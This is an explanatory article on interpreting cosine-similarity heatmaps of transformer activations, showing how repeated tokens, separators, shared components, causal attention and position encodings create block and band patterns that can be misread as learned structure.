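# Reading similarity heatmaps of transformer activations: how separators and repeated tokens create misleading block patterns

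## What a similarity heatmap of hidden states shows

A similarity heatmap is a square grid showing how alike a language model's internal vectors are at different positions in a text. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each piece of a text as a vector, or long list of numbers, and revise it in many successive layers before predicting what comes next. To study how a transformer represents a prompt, researchers often compare every pair of vectors from one layer and colour each cell of the grid by their similarity. Many of these heatmaps contain squares, stripes and regular lattices, which can be mistaken for evidence that the model has detected something such as a phrase boundary or the rule behind a sequence.

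Much of that structure has simpler causes. A word that occurs twice gets similar vectors both times, neighbouring positions draw on the same earlier text, all the vectors in a layer may share a common component, and in some models the vectors at commas and line breaks hardly vary. The similarities are reproducible, so calling such structure spurious is a judgement about the inference drawn from it. A bright patch is not evidence that the model has recognised the pattern if a cause unrelated to the pattern would have made the same cells bright.

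### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, word fragments, punctuation marks or line breaks. Separators are tokens that divide a sequence into parts, such as a comma, a line break or a vertical bar. A lookup table called the embedding assigns each vocabulary entry a vector of d numbers. The number d is the model's width, which is 768 in the base version of BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has an attention part that moves information between positions and a feed-forward part that works on each position separately.

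Both parts add their results to what is already there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. A position's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Because layers add to this vector rather than overwrite it, anything added early stays until a later layer adds its negative.

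### Building the map

The usual measure of likeness is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths.

To make a similarity map, run a prompt of T tokens through the model and keep the hidden states of one layer. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used software library, describes the output that holds them: one array for the embedding and one more for each layer. For a single prompt, the chosen array H has T rows and d columns. Divide every row by its own length to get Ĥ, then multiply Ĥ by its transpose:

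S = Ĥ Ĥᵀ

The heatmap for a prompt of T tokens has T rows and T columns, and cell (i, j) is the cosine between the hidden states at positions i and j. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) calls this a self-cosine-similarity matrix. The map is symmetric about its diagonal because x·y equals y·x, and the diagonal is all ones because every state has cosine 1 with itself. A twelve-token prompt therefore fills 144 cells from only 66 comparisons between different positions. If a plotting program stretches its palette from the lowest value to the highest, off-diagonal values running from 0.90 to 0.99 show as much contrast as values running from 0 to 0.9.

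An attention map of the same prompt is also a T by T square, often with the same axis labels, but its row i gives the weights that position i places on each position. The weights are never negative, and each row sums to 1. In a causal model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the half above the diagonal is empty. *Opening the Black Box* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2023) explains that a token's row shows what it attends to and its column shows what attends to it. A bright column without an equally bright matching row is common in an attention map but impossible in a similarity map, which is symmetric. High similarity between two positions also doesn't imply that one attends to the other, because both may have attended to a third. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025) plots both kinds of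 map for the same BERT attention head and the same text. In the last layer, the attention map has columns at the full stops and commas, while the map of output similarities has patches of high values in the squares between those columns.

### The choice of vectors and of measure

Published maps differ considerably in which activations they compare, and Halevi and colleagues did not use the residual stream. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. A map of one head's outputs leaves out the embedding and everything added by other heads and layers, so it can show a pattern that larger terms hide in the sum. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) isolated the total contribution of a single layer. In five of seven model families, they found that adjacent layers' contributions partly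 oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the contributions have equal length, each layer cancels about a fifth of what the previous one added. A map of contributions can therefore show structure that the next layer partly removes from the residual stream.

A researcher can also use the normalised input, the version of the hidden state that an attention or feed-forward part reads. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a state's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. The division doesn't change cosines. The weights may change them a lot by shrinking a coordinate that dominated the comparison or enlarging one that had little effect. The offset is the same vector at every position, so it pushes all the states towards the same direction. Llama models use a simpler variant with only the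 division and the weights. The last array that Hugging Face's code returns for Llama or GPT-2 has already gone through the final normalisation, so a sudden change in the map at the last layer may come from that step alone.

Ballout and colleagues plotted the raw dot products, HHᵀ, and Halevi and colleagues did the same with head outputs after setting the diagonal to zero. A raw dot product is the cosine multiplied by both lengths, so a long state can stand out even when its cosines are unremarkable. Suppose one state has length 10, the others have length 1, and its cosine with each of them is only 0.2. Its dot products with them are 2, while two of the other states with a cosine of 0.9 have a dot product of 0.9. The long state therefore appears as a bright stripe. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, subtracts the prompt's average state from every position before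 taking dot products, which gives a token covariance map. Each row of that map sums to zero, so some cells must be negative however similar the original states were. Dividing each centred state by its length as well gives the centred cosine. Below, "similarity map" means a map of plain cosines on the residual stream unless a study used something else.

### The level that chance produces

Two unrelated vectors of high dimension are almost always close to perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives how far their cosine typically is from 0. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0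 and standard deviation 1/√d.

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That is 0.016 at d = 4,096 and 0.036 at d = 768, where *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) treats three standard deviations, about 0.11, as the threshold of significance. The outputs of a single BERT head have only 64 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.125. A cosine of 0.2 between random directions is therefore unremarkable there, but it would be extremely unlikely in Llama's residual stream.

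Real vectors do not fill their space evenly, so comparing them with random vectors makes their cosines look more unusual than they are. Patrawala and colleagues calculated that a cosine below −0.1 between two random 4,096-dimensional vectors is a six-sigma event. When they instead drew each layer's contribution independently from that layer's actual contributions, a typical case of opposition between adjacent layers was only about a three-sigma event.

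### What a shared component does to the cosine

Most of the structure in similarity maps follows from one short calculation. Let two hidden states have a vector in common, and let the rest of each be unrelated to the rest of the other:

x = s·c + u,  y = s·c + v

Here c, u and v are vectors of length 1 pointing in independent directions, and s is the length of the shared component, measured against the length of the independent part. In high dimension the products c·u, c·v and u·v are all close to 0, so the dot product x·y is close to s². The squared length of each state is close to s² + 1. Hence

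cos(x, y) ≈ s² / (1 + s²)

with an error of the order of 1/√d. A shared component half as long as the independent part gives a cosine of 0.2. At s = 1 the cosine is 0.5, at s = 2 it is 0.8 and at s = 3 it is 0.9. Put differently, the cosine is the fraction of the squared length that the two states have in common. If the component has length a in one state and b in the other, the formula becomes ab / (√(1+a²) √(1+b²)).

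The formula can also be used to calculate the relative length of the common part from the cosine. Under this model of the states, a cosine of 0.8 means the common part is twice as long as the rest. But the cosine doesn't identify the common part, which could represent a grammatical role or the word "dog", or could be a constant that the layer adds everywhere.

Constants of that kind are large in some models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the hidden states at the ends of different prompts, which ought to have little in common, and measured average cosines of about 0.2 (s = 0.5) in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 (s = 2) in a Pythia model. A cell at 0.8 that stands out against a background of 0.2 would be invisible against a background of 0.8.

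The background similarity can also change between stages of one computation. *TextNCA* (2026), which introduces an experimental language model based on cellular automata, includes a heatmap of 15 token states. The similarity of "Paris" and "France" rose from 0.48 at the embedding to 0.57 at the final step, while the median for arbitrary pairs rose from 0.22 to 0.43, so the gap between them shrank from 0.26 to 0.14. The paper recommends comparing each pair with the background of the same step. For a transformer, the equivalent is the background of the same layer.

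### The shapes and a running example

If bright cells come from shared components, the thing to find out about any figure on a map is which positions share one, and why. A small prompt makes the possibilities concrete:

dog cat dog | red blue red | five nine five |

It has twelve positions, counting each word and each vertical bar as one token and leaving out the start marker that some models insert. The bars are at positions 4, 8 and 12. Every group follows the rule A B A, in which the third word repeats the first. (Many tokenisers encode a word together with the space before it, so in practice the opening "dog" may be a different token from the later one. The example ignores this.)

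| Shape on the map | Which positions share a component | Where it would lie in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Solid square | A run of neighbours, each with all the others | Positions 5 to 7, "red blue red" |
| Grid of dots | Scattered positions, each with all the others | The bars at 4, 8 and 12 |
| Stripe | One position with all the rest, more than the rest with each other | Row 1 and column 1, for the first token |
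| Band along the diagonal | Each position with its neighbours, less with distance | Cells (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and so on |
| Parallel diagonal | Each position with the one a fixed distance later | Cells (1, 5), (2, 6), (3, 7) and so on |

Stripes can appear when hidden states contain different amounts of a shared component. If every state contains this component at length 1, plus an orthogonal part of its own that is also of length 1, the map has a uniform background of 0.5. If one state has the shared component at length 3 instead, its cosines with the others rise to 0.67 and it appears as a bright stripe. A state without the component appears as a dark stripe.

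### What recognition of the rule would predict

A word's role is its place in the abstract pattern, whichever word fills it. If a model has recognised the rule and encodes the role in each hidden state, words in the same role share a component, so their hidden states should be similar across groups. The middle words "cat", "blue" and "nine" should resemble one another more than "cat" resembles "red", and the same goes for the three opening words and the three closing words. If the model encodes only the letters A and B, opening words should also resemble closing words from other groups. The similarity between the two "dogs" is not evidence either way, since they are the same word.

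In a causal model, the prediction is weaker for the first group. A B A and A B B are identical until the third word, so the hidden states of the first "dog" and of "cat" cannot contain information about which pattern the sequence follows. In BERT they can, because it reads in both directions.

Researchers have found the predicted kind of similarity, but on maps with a different design. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B groups of arbitrary tokens in the pattern A B A or A B B. Each row and column of their maps represented a whole prompt, and the prompts were compared at one fixed position. The same token played A in some prompts and B in others. On such a map, vectors that encode the role should form two solid blocks, and vectors that encode the token should form three diagonal bands.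 At the third word, the outputs of certain early attention heads formed mainly the blocks, but the bands were still visible, so some information about the particular token remained. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on similar sequences without separators. The corresponding heads again produced very similar outputs for sequences with the same rule, whatever their tokens. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, report grouping by pattern type for longer sequences such as ABCDDCBA.

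A map of the single prompt above has no such contrast. Every group has the same length and follows the same rule, so a word's role never varies independently of its distance from the nearest bar. The nine cells that compare different words in the same position within their groups all lie on the two diagonals four and eight steps from the main one, as do the three cells that compare one bar with another.

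## How repeated tokens draw grids, diagonals and solid squares

In Llama, Mistral and other models with rotary position encoding, position enters inside the attention heads. Before the first layer, each position therefore holds only its token's embedding, and two positions with the same token have identical vectors, with a cosine similarity of 1. GPT-2 and BERT add a position vector to each embedding, so the vectors for a repeated token start out similar but not identical.

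Without added position vectors, the brightest cells of the first map are those where two positions hold the same token. The same-token matrix has 1 in these cells and 0 elsewhere, and you can fill it in from the prompt without a model. The map's other cells hold the cosines between different embeddings, which tend to be higher for related words.

### Counting the bright cells

The map of the running example, "dog cat dog | red blue red | five nine five |", has 132 cells off the main diagonal. The three bars form three pairs, and each pair accounts for two cells, making 6. The repeated words account for another 6, namely (1, 3), (5, 7), (9, 11) and their mirror images.

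A token that occurs f times fills f(f − 1) cells off the diagonal. If the prompt grows to G groups, each with new words, the bars fill G(G − 1) cells and the repeated words fill only 2G.

| Groups | Off-diagonal cells | Cells joining two bars | Cells joining a repeated word | Bars' share of the same-token cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,560 | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 25 | 9,900 | 600 | 50 | 92% |
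| 100 | 159,600 | 9,900 | 200 | 98% |

A quarter of the positions are bars, so as the prompt gets longer, the bars' share of the map approaches a quarter of a quarter, or one sixteenth. The repeated words' share falls towards zero. On a long prompt, a reader therefore mostly sees the grid of separators, although the rule A B A concerns only the words between them.

The few cells that do depend on the rule also appear without a trained model. In an A B A group the first and third words match, and in an A B B group such as "dog cat cat" the second and third do. A reader can therefore tell the two rules apart on a map of the embeddings, even if the embedding table contains random vectors. Seeing the rule on a map is not evidence that any layer has computed it.

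### Which repeats draw which shapes

Suppose a phrase of L tokens occurs twice, the second time d positions after the first. Each token in the second copy matches its counterpart in the first, which makes L bright cells, each one step down and one step right of the last. These cells form a line segment parallel to the main diagonal and d steps away from it. A third copy at the same spacing adds a second segment at distance d and one at 2d.

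A separator at every fourth position produces isolated dots where every fourth row crosses every fourth column. If the groups between separators differ in length, the grid is unevenly spaced but still complete, because each separator's row has a bright cell in every other separator's column. A run of one token, such as "no no no no", fills a solid square on the diagonal because every token in the run matches every other. If the same token forms another run later, two rectangles also appear off the diagonal, where the rows of one run cross the columns of the other.

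Prompts with worked examples combine these shapes. If each example contains the same k tokens of template text, such as "Question:" and "Answer:", then G examples give kG(G − 1) bright cells. Six template tokens in ten examples produce 540. Neighbouring template tokens form short diagonals, and the whole pattern is a grid that looks as if the model has aligned the examples with one another.

### Dot plots in genetics and text

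Geneticists have drawn same-token matrices, which they call dot plots, since 1970, when Adrian Gibbs and George McIntyre introduced them for comparing biological sequences. DNA has only four letters, so if the letters are equally common, two unrelated positions match a quarter of the time and chance matches crowd the plot. One remedy is to draw a dot only where several consecutive letters match. Three consecutive letters match by chance in one cell out of 64.

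In *Methods and Apparatus for Detecting and Displaying Similarities in Large Datasets*, a Lucent Technologies patent, Baker, Church and colleagues (1999) applied the method to text and program code, using words or whole lines of code as the tokens. Their plot of 3,400 lines of C code has sharp diagonal segments where sections of 100 and 200 lines recur. Another plot covers 37 million words of Canadian parliamentary debates, with the English version first and the French version after it. Each language forms a darker square because it mostly repeats its own words. A faint diagonal also crosses the quarter that compares English with French, since names and numbers often stay the same in translation.

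Frequent tokens caused the same trouble in dot plots as separators do on a similarity map. In a plot of 185,000 lines of code, blank lines and stock syntax produced so many dots that the significant repeats were hard to see. Baker and colleagues proposed weighting each dot by 1/f, where f is how often the token occurs. A token fills f² cells, including those on the main diagonal, so the weighting reduces the sum of its dots from f² to f.

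In the prompt with 25 groups, each cell that joins two bars would have weight 1/25, and each cell that joins a repeated word would have weight 1/2. The weights of the 600 bar cells then add up to 24 and those of the 50 word cells to 25, so the lattice no longer dominates. For very long sequences, the patent's method skips tokens at or above a chosen frequency, which also saves a lot of computation. The plot of the debates used a limit of 20, which would remove the bar from the 25-group prompt. An analysis of hidden states can similarly leave out every same-token cell.

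Dot plots of proteins also contain solid-looking squares, which depend on the amino acids in a region but not on their order. *A unified view of low complexity regions (LCRs) across species* studies stretches of protein in which a few amino acids recur very often. Such a stretch appears as a dense square on the diagonal, and two stretches of similar composition produce another dense square where they cross. Biologists use these squares to find low complexity regions.

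The same goes for a passage with a small vocabulary. If q equally common tokens fill a passage in random order, about 1/q of its cells match. A long string of zeros and ones therefore fills about half its square, which looks like a uniform block when the plotting program combines several cells into each pixel. A reader could easily mistake the block for a unit that the model represents separately from the surrounding text.

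Condensing a long sequence into a readable heatmap can also create patterns. Sweeten, Schatz and Phillippy (2024), in *ModDotPlot*, examined heatmaps of a highly repetitive part of the human X chromosome. An older program, StainedGlass, cut the sequence into windows of 2,000 letters and produced a checkered map with streaks of apparently low similarity. The DNA in that region repeats about every 2,050 letters, so each window began at a slightly different point in the repeat. Windows of 5,000 letters removed the checks but made the picture coarser. Averaging hidden states over fixed windows could have a similar effect. For example, if the text repeats in groups of four tokens and each window covers five, the window and group boundaries line up only every 20 tokens.

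### How the pattern survives in later layers

Two copies of a token stop being identical once they have attended to different context, but they still share the embedding because the residual stream carries it forward. Each state is the embedding e plus r, which is everything the layers have added.

Suppose r is ρ times as long as e, and the additions at the two positions are unrelated. The formula for a shared component then gives

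cos ≈ 1 / (1 + ρ²)

The cosine falls to 0.2 when the additions are twice as long as the embedding, and to 0.1 when they are three times as long. The two "dog" cells can therefore look almost like the background even if no layer has removed the embedding.

In practice, the additions at two copies of a word are usually related. When two positions hold similar vectors, the feed-forward part usually adds similar outputs. In the first layer, much of what it adds at "dog" depends on the word "dog". But layers can also speed up the fading by adding a vector that points against the embedding, so how long the pattern lasts has to be measured.

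*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measured how often the input token could be identified from a hidden state in BERT. Hidden states stayed close to their input embeddings up to layer 4, and the identification rate then fell roughly linearly with depth. With a transformation trained to recover the embedding, most tokens remained identifiable in every layer. A transformation trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12, because the information about the token had changed form.

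If the layers re-encode "dog" in the same way at both positions, the two states can still appear similar on the map after both have stopped resembling the embedding. Their similarity to the embedding sets a lower limit on their similarity to each other. If each state has a cosine of 0.8 with the embedding, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.28, and it is 0.64 if the remaining parts of the two states are orthogonal to each other.

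The original vector also fades in other measurements. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) looked up the token embeddings closest to each hidden state and found that from about layer 8 the states could no longer be interpreted in terms of the embedding. *OrthoRank* (2025) tracked positions through the layers of Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Each position's state changed little from one layer to the next, but the changes accumulated, and by the last layer its cosine similarity to its early state was low.

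Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested how token identity affects similarity across separate passages. They ran 1,024 passages through each of six models and compared the states at the last position with the final-layer states of all the passages. After only the first layer, a state was already closer to its own passage's final state than to the average of the others. This advantage shrank when they compared only passages ending in the same token, so part of the early similarity comes from the token itself. Some of the advantage remained, and it also survived when they removed each state's component along its token's embedding, so the first layer had probably already added some information about the wider context.

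Different tokens can also end up with nearly the same state. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, put pairs such as "their" and "there", "1847" and "1851", or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" into otherwise identical sentences. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the average distance between the paired states was close to zero in all but the last few layers, and for the numbers it stayed small in those too. They measured straight-line distance, which is also small when both vectors are short, so the early cosines may not have been high. Still, the result suggests that similar surroundings can brighten a cell where no token repeats. In the running example, "cat", "blue" and "nine" all have similar surroundings.

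### Heads and neurons that respond to duplicates

Some attention heads reinforce the same-token pattern. A duplicate-token head gives most of its attention to copies of the current token, including the current position. In GPT-2 Small, three heads in the first layer do this to some degree. Head 5 spreads its attention almost evenly over all the copies, however far back they are. Head 1's attention to copies decays exponentially with distance. Head 10 has the same decay, but only about a quarter of its attention goes to copies. Some very common tokens are exceptions for head 5, which seems to treat the full stop, the comma and "and" as a group.

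A short calculation explains why such a head brightens the map. GPT-2's input at position i is the token's embedding e plus a position vector pᵢ. If the head places weights w₁, w₂ and so on at the copies, and the weights add up to 1, then apart from a scale factor it reads

Σ wⱼ (e + pⱼ) = e + Σ wⱼ pⱼ

The token's part is e no matter how many copies there are. The head passes this sum through a fixed linear map and adds the result to the residual stream, so every "dog", including the first, receives the same "dog" vector plus a second part that depends on where the copies are.

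Neurons in the first feed-forward part, such as neuron 1168, can use that second part to detect a repeat. The later a token's position, the less it contributes to this neuron through head 5. If a word at position 500 also occurred at position 200, head 5 averages the contributions of the two positions, so the neuron receives more than it would from position 500 alone. A new word at position 100 would contribute even more through head 5. But other heads, most of which look only at about the last 30 tokens, supply an opposing signal that depends on the current position.

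If we treat layer normalisation as a fixed scale, the position signals for a new word add up to about −0.2 after the first 200 tokens of the text. Earlier copies that are on average 100 tokens back add about 1.0. The neuron tends to respond to words that recur perhaps once a paragraph, not to common words that recur every few tokens.

A neuron of this kind can make different words look alike because, whenever it is active, it adds a multiple of the same output vector, whichever word has recurred. Neuron 1168 activates only when repeats are much farther apart than a twelve-token prompt allows, but a neuron with a shorter range would give the last words of the three groups, "dog", "red" and "five", a shared component. Their similarity would look like an encoding of the role "third item in A B A". It would be equally present in A B B, where the third word is also a repeat, so it would show that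 the model detects repetition but not whether it distinguishes the two rules.

### Long runs of a single token

A prompt of one word repeated many times gives the simplest map, a solid square, if the model adds no position vectors. Every position then starts with the same vector. An attention head averages these identical vectors, so its output is the same for any weights that add up to 1. Rotary encoding changes only the weights, so it makes no difference here. The feed-forward part receives equal inputs and returns equal outputs, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer.

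*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) applies this argument to models with rotary encoding, certain other relative encodings, or no position encoding. GPT-2 is an exception because it uses learned position vectors. In the other models, the input and architecture make the map of such a prompt a solid square of ones in every layer, regardless of what the model learned in training.

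Most prompts have at least one token before the run, even if it is only a start marker. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that the influence of these earlier tokens fades as the run gets longer. If k prefix tokens are followed by n copies of one token, then as n grows, the state of the last copy converges to the state the token would have if it were the entire prompt.

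The proof starts with one attention layer. Each copy contributes the same vector v to the average, while the prefix tokens contribute vectors v₁ to vₖ. For the token on its own, the average is simply v. For the last copy in the run, it differs from v only through the prefix:

difference = Σ αⱼ (vⱼ − v), summed over the k prefix tokens

Here αⱼ is the attention weight on prefix token j. The attention scores are bounded, so no single token can receive more than C/n of the attention for some constant C. If none of the vectors is longer than r, the difference is at most 2rkC/n. Doubling the number of copies halves this bound. The feed-forward part can enlarge a difference only by a bounded factor, so the proof extends to any fixed number of layers by induction.

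The theorem covers rotary encoding and any other bounded method that affects only how attention weights are computed. In a long run, late copies approach a common vector and so become more like one another, while early copies retain more of the prefix. The square drawn by the run should therefore become more even towards its bottom right corner.

Yona and colleagues checked the first step in Llama 2. They recorded the first attention layer's output for "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla", each on its own without a start marker. They also placed 500 copies of each after a start marker and the words "some prefix:". The distance between the two outputs shrank visibly after relatively few copies. The theorem can't be used to predict how many copies this takes, because it leaves the constants unspecified.

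At an early layer of Llama 2, the norm of the repeated tokens' hidden states also rose with the number of repeats, until it was close to that of the start marker and far above the average for ordinary text. This happens because of how the first attention layer marks the beginning of a text. Its heads mostly attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token can attend only to itself, which produces a distinctive output. A token deep in a long run has almost nothing but copies of itself to attend to, so its output is nearly the same as the first token's.

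A few neurons in a later feed-forward layer respond to that output by adding very large values, called massive activations. In ordinary text, these values help make the first token an attention sink, which receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. When Yona and colleagues set these neurons to zero, the activation vectors of both the start marker and the repeated tokens became much shorter. On a similarity map, the shared addition should brighten the cells where a long run of repeated tokens meets the first token. It should brighten them even more on a map of raw dot products, because both vectors are long.

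This growth required 450 repeats in the first Llama 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 2, repeating some tokens, including "Another", "bit" and "dust", did not trigger it. A run of a few dozen tokens is far shorter, so a bright square there more likely comes from the repeated embedding and the context that the copies share.

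## How position and shared attention make neighbouring tokens look alike

Neighbouring tokens often have similar hidden states even when no token in the prompt repeats, which gives many similarity maps a bright band along the main diagonal. In a causal model, much of this band appears because neighbouring positions can attend to nearly the same tokens. Position 51, for example, can attend to every token that position 50 can, plus one more.

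### Why overlapping averages look alike

When a head attends to a position, it takes in that position's value vector, which it computes from the hidden state there. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, and the value vectors v₁, v₂ and so on all have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. Positions k and m, with k smaller than m, then receive the averages

a_k = (v₁ + … + v_k) / k,  a_m = (v₁ + … + v_m) / m

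Only the first k vectors occur in both averages. Each of them contributes 1/(km) to the dot product, so the total is 1/m. The averages have lengths 1/√k and 1/√m, and dividing by both gives

cos(a_k, a_m) = √(k/m)

The cosine is 0.91 for positions 5 and 6, 0.99 for positions 50 and 51, and 0.71 for positions 50 and 100. It depends only on the ratio of k to m, so cells of equal brightness lie on straight lines from the top left corner, and the band is a wedge. The earlier positions with a cosine of at least 0.9 go back only to position 9 for position 10, but to position 81 for position 100 and to position 810 for position 1,000. The bottom right of a long map can therefore look like a solid block, although nothing in the text begins or ends there.

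In the running example, the formula gives 0.91 for "red" and "blue" at positions 5 and 6, and 0.89 for the bar and "red" at positions 4 and 5. The band runs through the bars without a visible break, so uniform averaging does not separate the groups.

Further layers average vectors that are already averages. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that under a causal mask, the context of every token converges exponentially towards the first token as the number of layers grows. At position 10, a second round of even averaging raises the first token's share from 10% to 29% and lowers the tenth token's from 10% to 1%. It also raises the cosine between positions 5 and 10 from 0.71 to 0.95. This calculation leaves out the residual stream.

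### When attention is uneven or the vectors overlap

Attention in an untrained transformer is close to even. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, analysed a network with random weights, a width of 768 and 12 heads. Its pre-softmax attention scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.09, so a token scoring one standard deviation above the mean gets about 9% more attention than one with an average score. The variance of the attention output at position m falls as 1/m, like that of the averages above. Chi and colleagues also trained a 162-million-parameter model on web text, without position encodings. Its lowest layer still had nearly even attention and variance that fell with position, but its higher layers departed from both patterns.

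Their analysis can also be used to work out how much a token's own embedding weakens the band. In the random network, the squared length of the first attention output at position m is about R/m times that of the embedding, with R = 236. If neighbouring embeddings are unrelated, the cosine between the sums is

√(k/m) · R / √((R + k)(R + m))

The extra factor lowers the cosine from 0.91 to 0.89 for positions 5 and 6, from 0.99 to 0.82 for positions 50 and 51, and from almost 1 to 0.32 for positions 500 and 501. The drop grows because the average gets shorter as it takes in more tokens, while the embedding stays the same length. We should therefore expect a bright block at late positions on a map of attention outputs, but on a map of the residual stream only if those outputs are long compared with the rest of the state.

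Value vectors that are not orthogonal have the opposite effect. If every pair has cosine c, averaging cancels their differences but keeps what they have in common, and the formula for the averages becomes

√(k/m) · √((1 + (m − 1)c) / (1 + (k − 1)c))

*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, excluding attention sinks, the median cosine between value vectors is about 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma. Setting c, the cosine between value vectors, to 0.1 raises the cosine for positions 50 and 100 from 0.71 to 0.96, and setting it to 0.4 raises it to 0.99. Even slight similarity between value vectors can turn most of the wedge into a uniformly bright background.

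### The band in untrained networks

Zuo and colleagues tested how common the band is in small causal transformers without position encodings. Their standard model had six layers and 10.6 million parameters, and they trained it with five random seeds on each of four tasks that depend on position. The tasks were adding numbers of up to three digits, reversing a string of up to 16 digits, finding where a digit first occurs in a string, and working out how a second string rearranges the digits of the first.

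They measured the band with an adjacency score. For each row, the score is the fraction of pairs of cells up to the diagonal in which the cell nearer the diagonal has the higher cosine. A random map scores about 0.5, and a map that follows √(k/m) scores 1. Because the score depends only on the order of the cosines, a faint gradient from 0.990 to 0.999 can score as high as a strong one.

| Task | Network | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
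|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Untrained | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition | Trained | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Reversal | Untrained | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reversal | Trained | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Indexing | Untrained | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Indexing | Trained | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Ordering | Untrained | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordering | Trained | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

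The score rises from about 0.5 at the embeddings to at least 0.8 after one layer. From that layer on, the untrained networks score at least as high as the trained ones. The trained networks score highest in layers 2 and 3 and then lose some of the pattern. A band on a trained model's heatmap is therefore not evidence that it learned to group neighbouring words during training. An untrained copy of the same model is a useful control.

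The result depends on the initial weights. Zuo and colleagues normally drew these with a standard deviation of 0.02. When they used 0.2, the first layer's score was only 0.55, because large weights make attention uneven. In the network that Chi and colleagues analysed, the same tenfold increase would raise the standard deviation of the attention scores from 0.09 to about 9, so one token could get thousands of times as much attention as another. Shifting the mean of the weights from 0 to 8 left the first layer's score at 0.97 but lowered the later layers' scores to between 0.53 and 0.65. Both settings are unusual in practice.

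Model size mattered less. On the reversal task, going from 6 to 24 layers lowered the trained model's first-layer score from 0.91 to 0.84 and its last-layer score from 0.83 to 0.75. Widening the six-layer model from 192 to 768 dimensions raised the last-layer score from 0.73 to 0.93, although the narrowest version solved only 56% of the test problems. All these models are tiny, and most of their inputs were 22 characters or shorter, so the scores can't be applied to a large language model reading prose.

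The band also depends on the causal mask. When Zuo and colleagues let attention run in both directions, the maps looked random, even with learned position vectors added to get the model to train. Without a mask, a head that attends evenly gives every position the same average, which brightens the whole map rather than just the diagonal.

Training can also make the activations of nearby tokens more similar. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measured how strongly activations correlate across positions and linked this correlation to features that stay active over long stretches of text. In models trained on synthetic data, each part of the correlation appeared when the model learned the corresponding hidden variable. Removing a persistent variable from the activations significantly reduced the correlation, but removing a non-persistent one did not. A band much stronger or longer than the one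 in an untrained copy of the model may therefore reflect something the model has learned, such as the topic of a passage.

### The contribution of position vectors

The position vectors in models such as GPT-2 and BERT can create a band before any attention takes place. The original 2017 transformer used fixed vectors made of sines and cosines at several frequencies. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of terms cos(ωd), where d is the distance between the positions and ω is a frequency. This sum depends only on the distance, so the band has the same width all the way down the map instead of widening like the wedge.

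GPT-2 learns its position vectors during training. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, examined all 1,024 of them in GPT-2 small. Each vector has 768 coordinates, but three dimensions account for 90% of the variance, and in those dimensions the positions lie along a helix. Vectors a full turn apart point in similar directions, so cosine similarity rises and falls with the distance between positions. On a heatmap, this can produce extra bands parallel to the diagonal, which a reader could mistake for a sign of text that repeats at a fixed interval.

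Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, found a similar rise and fall in the 350-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT but not in its other sizes. In Galactica, a model trained on academic papers, the smaller versions showed it, while the largest came closer to a simple decline with distance. The peaks occur at different places in different models, so Luo and Love think they are unlikely to reflect the structure of text.

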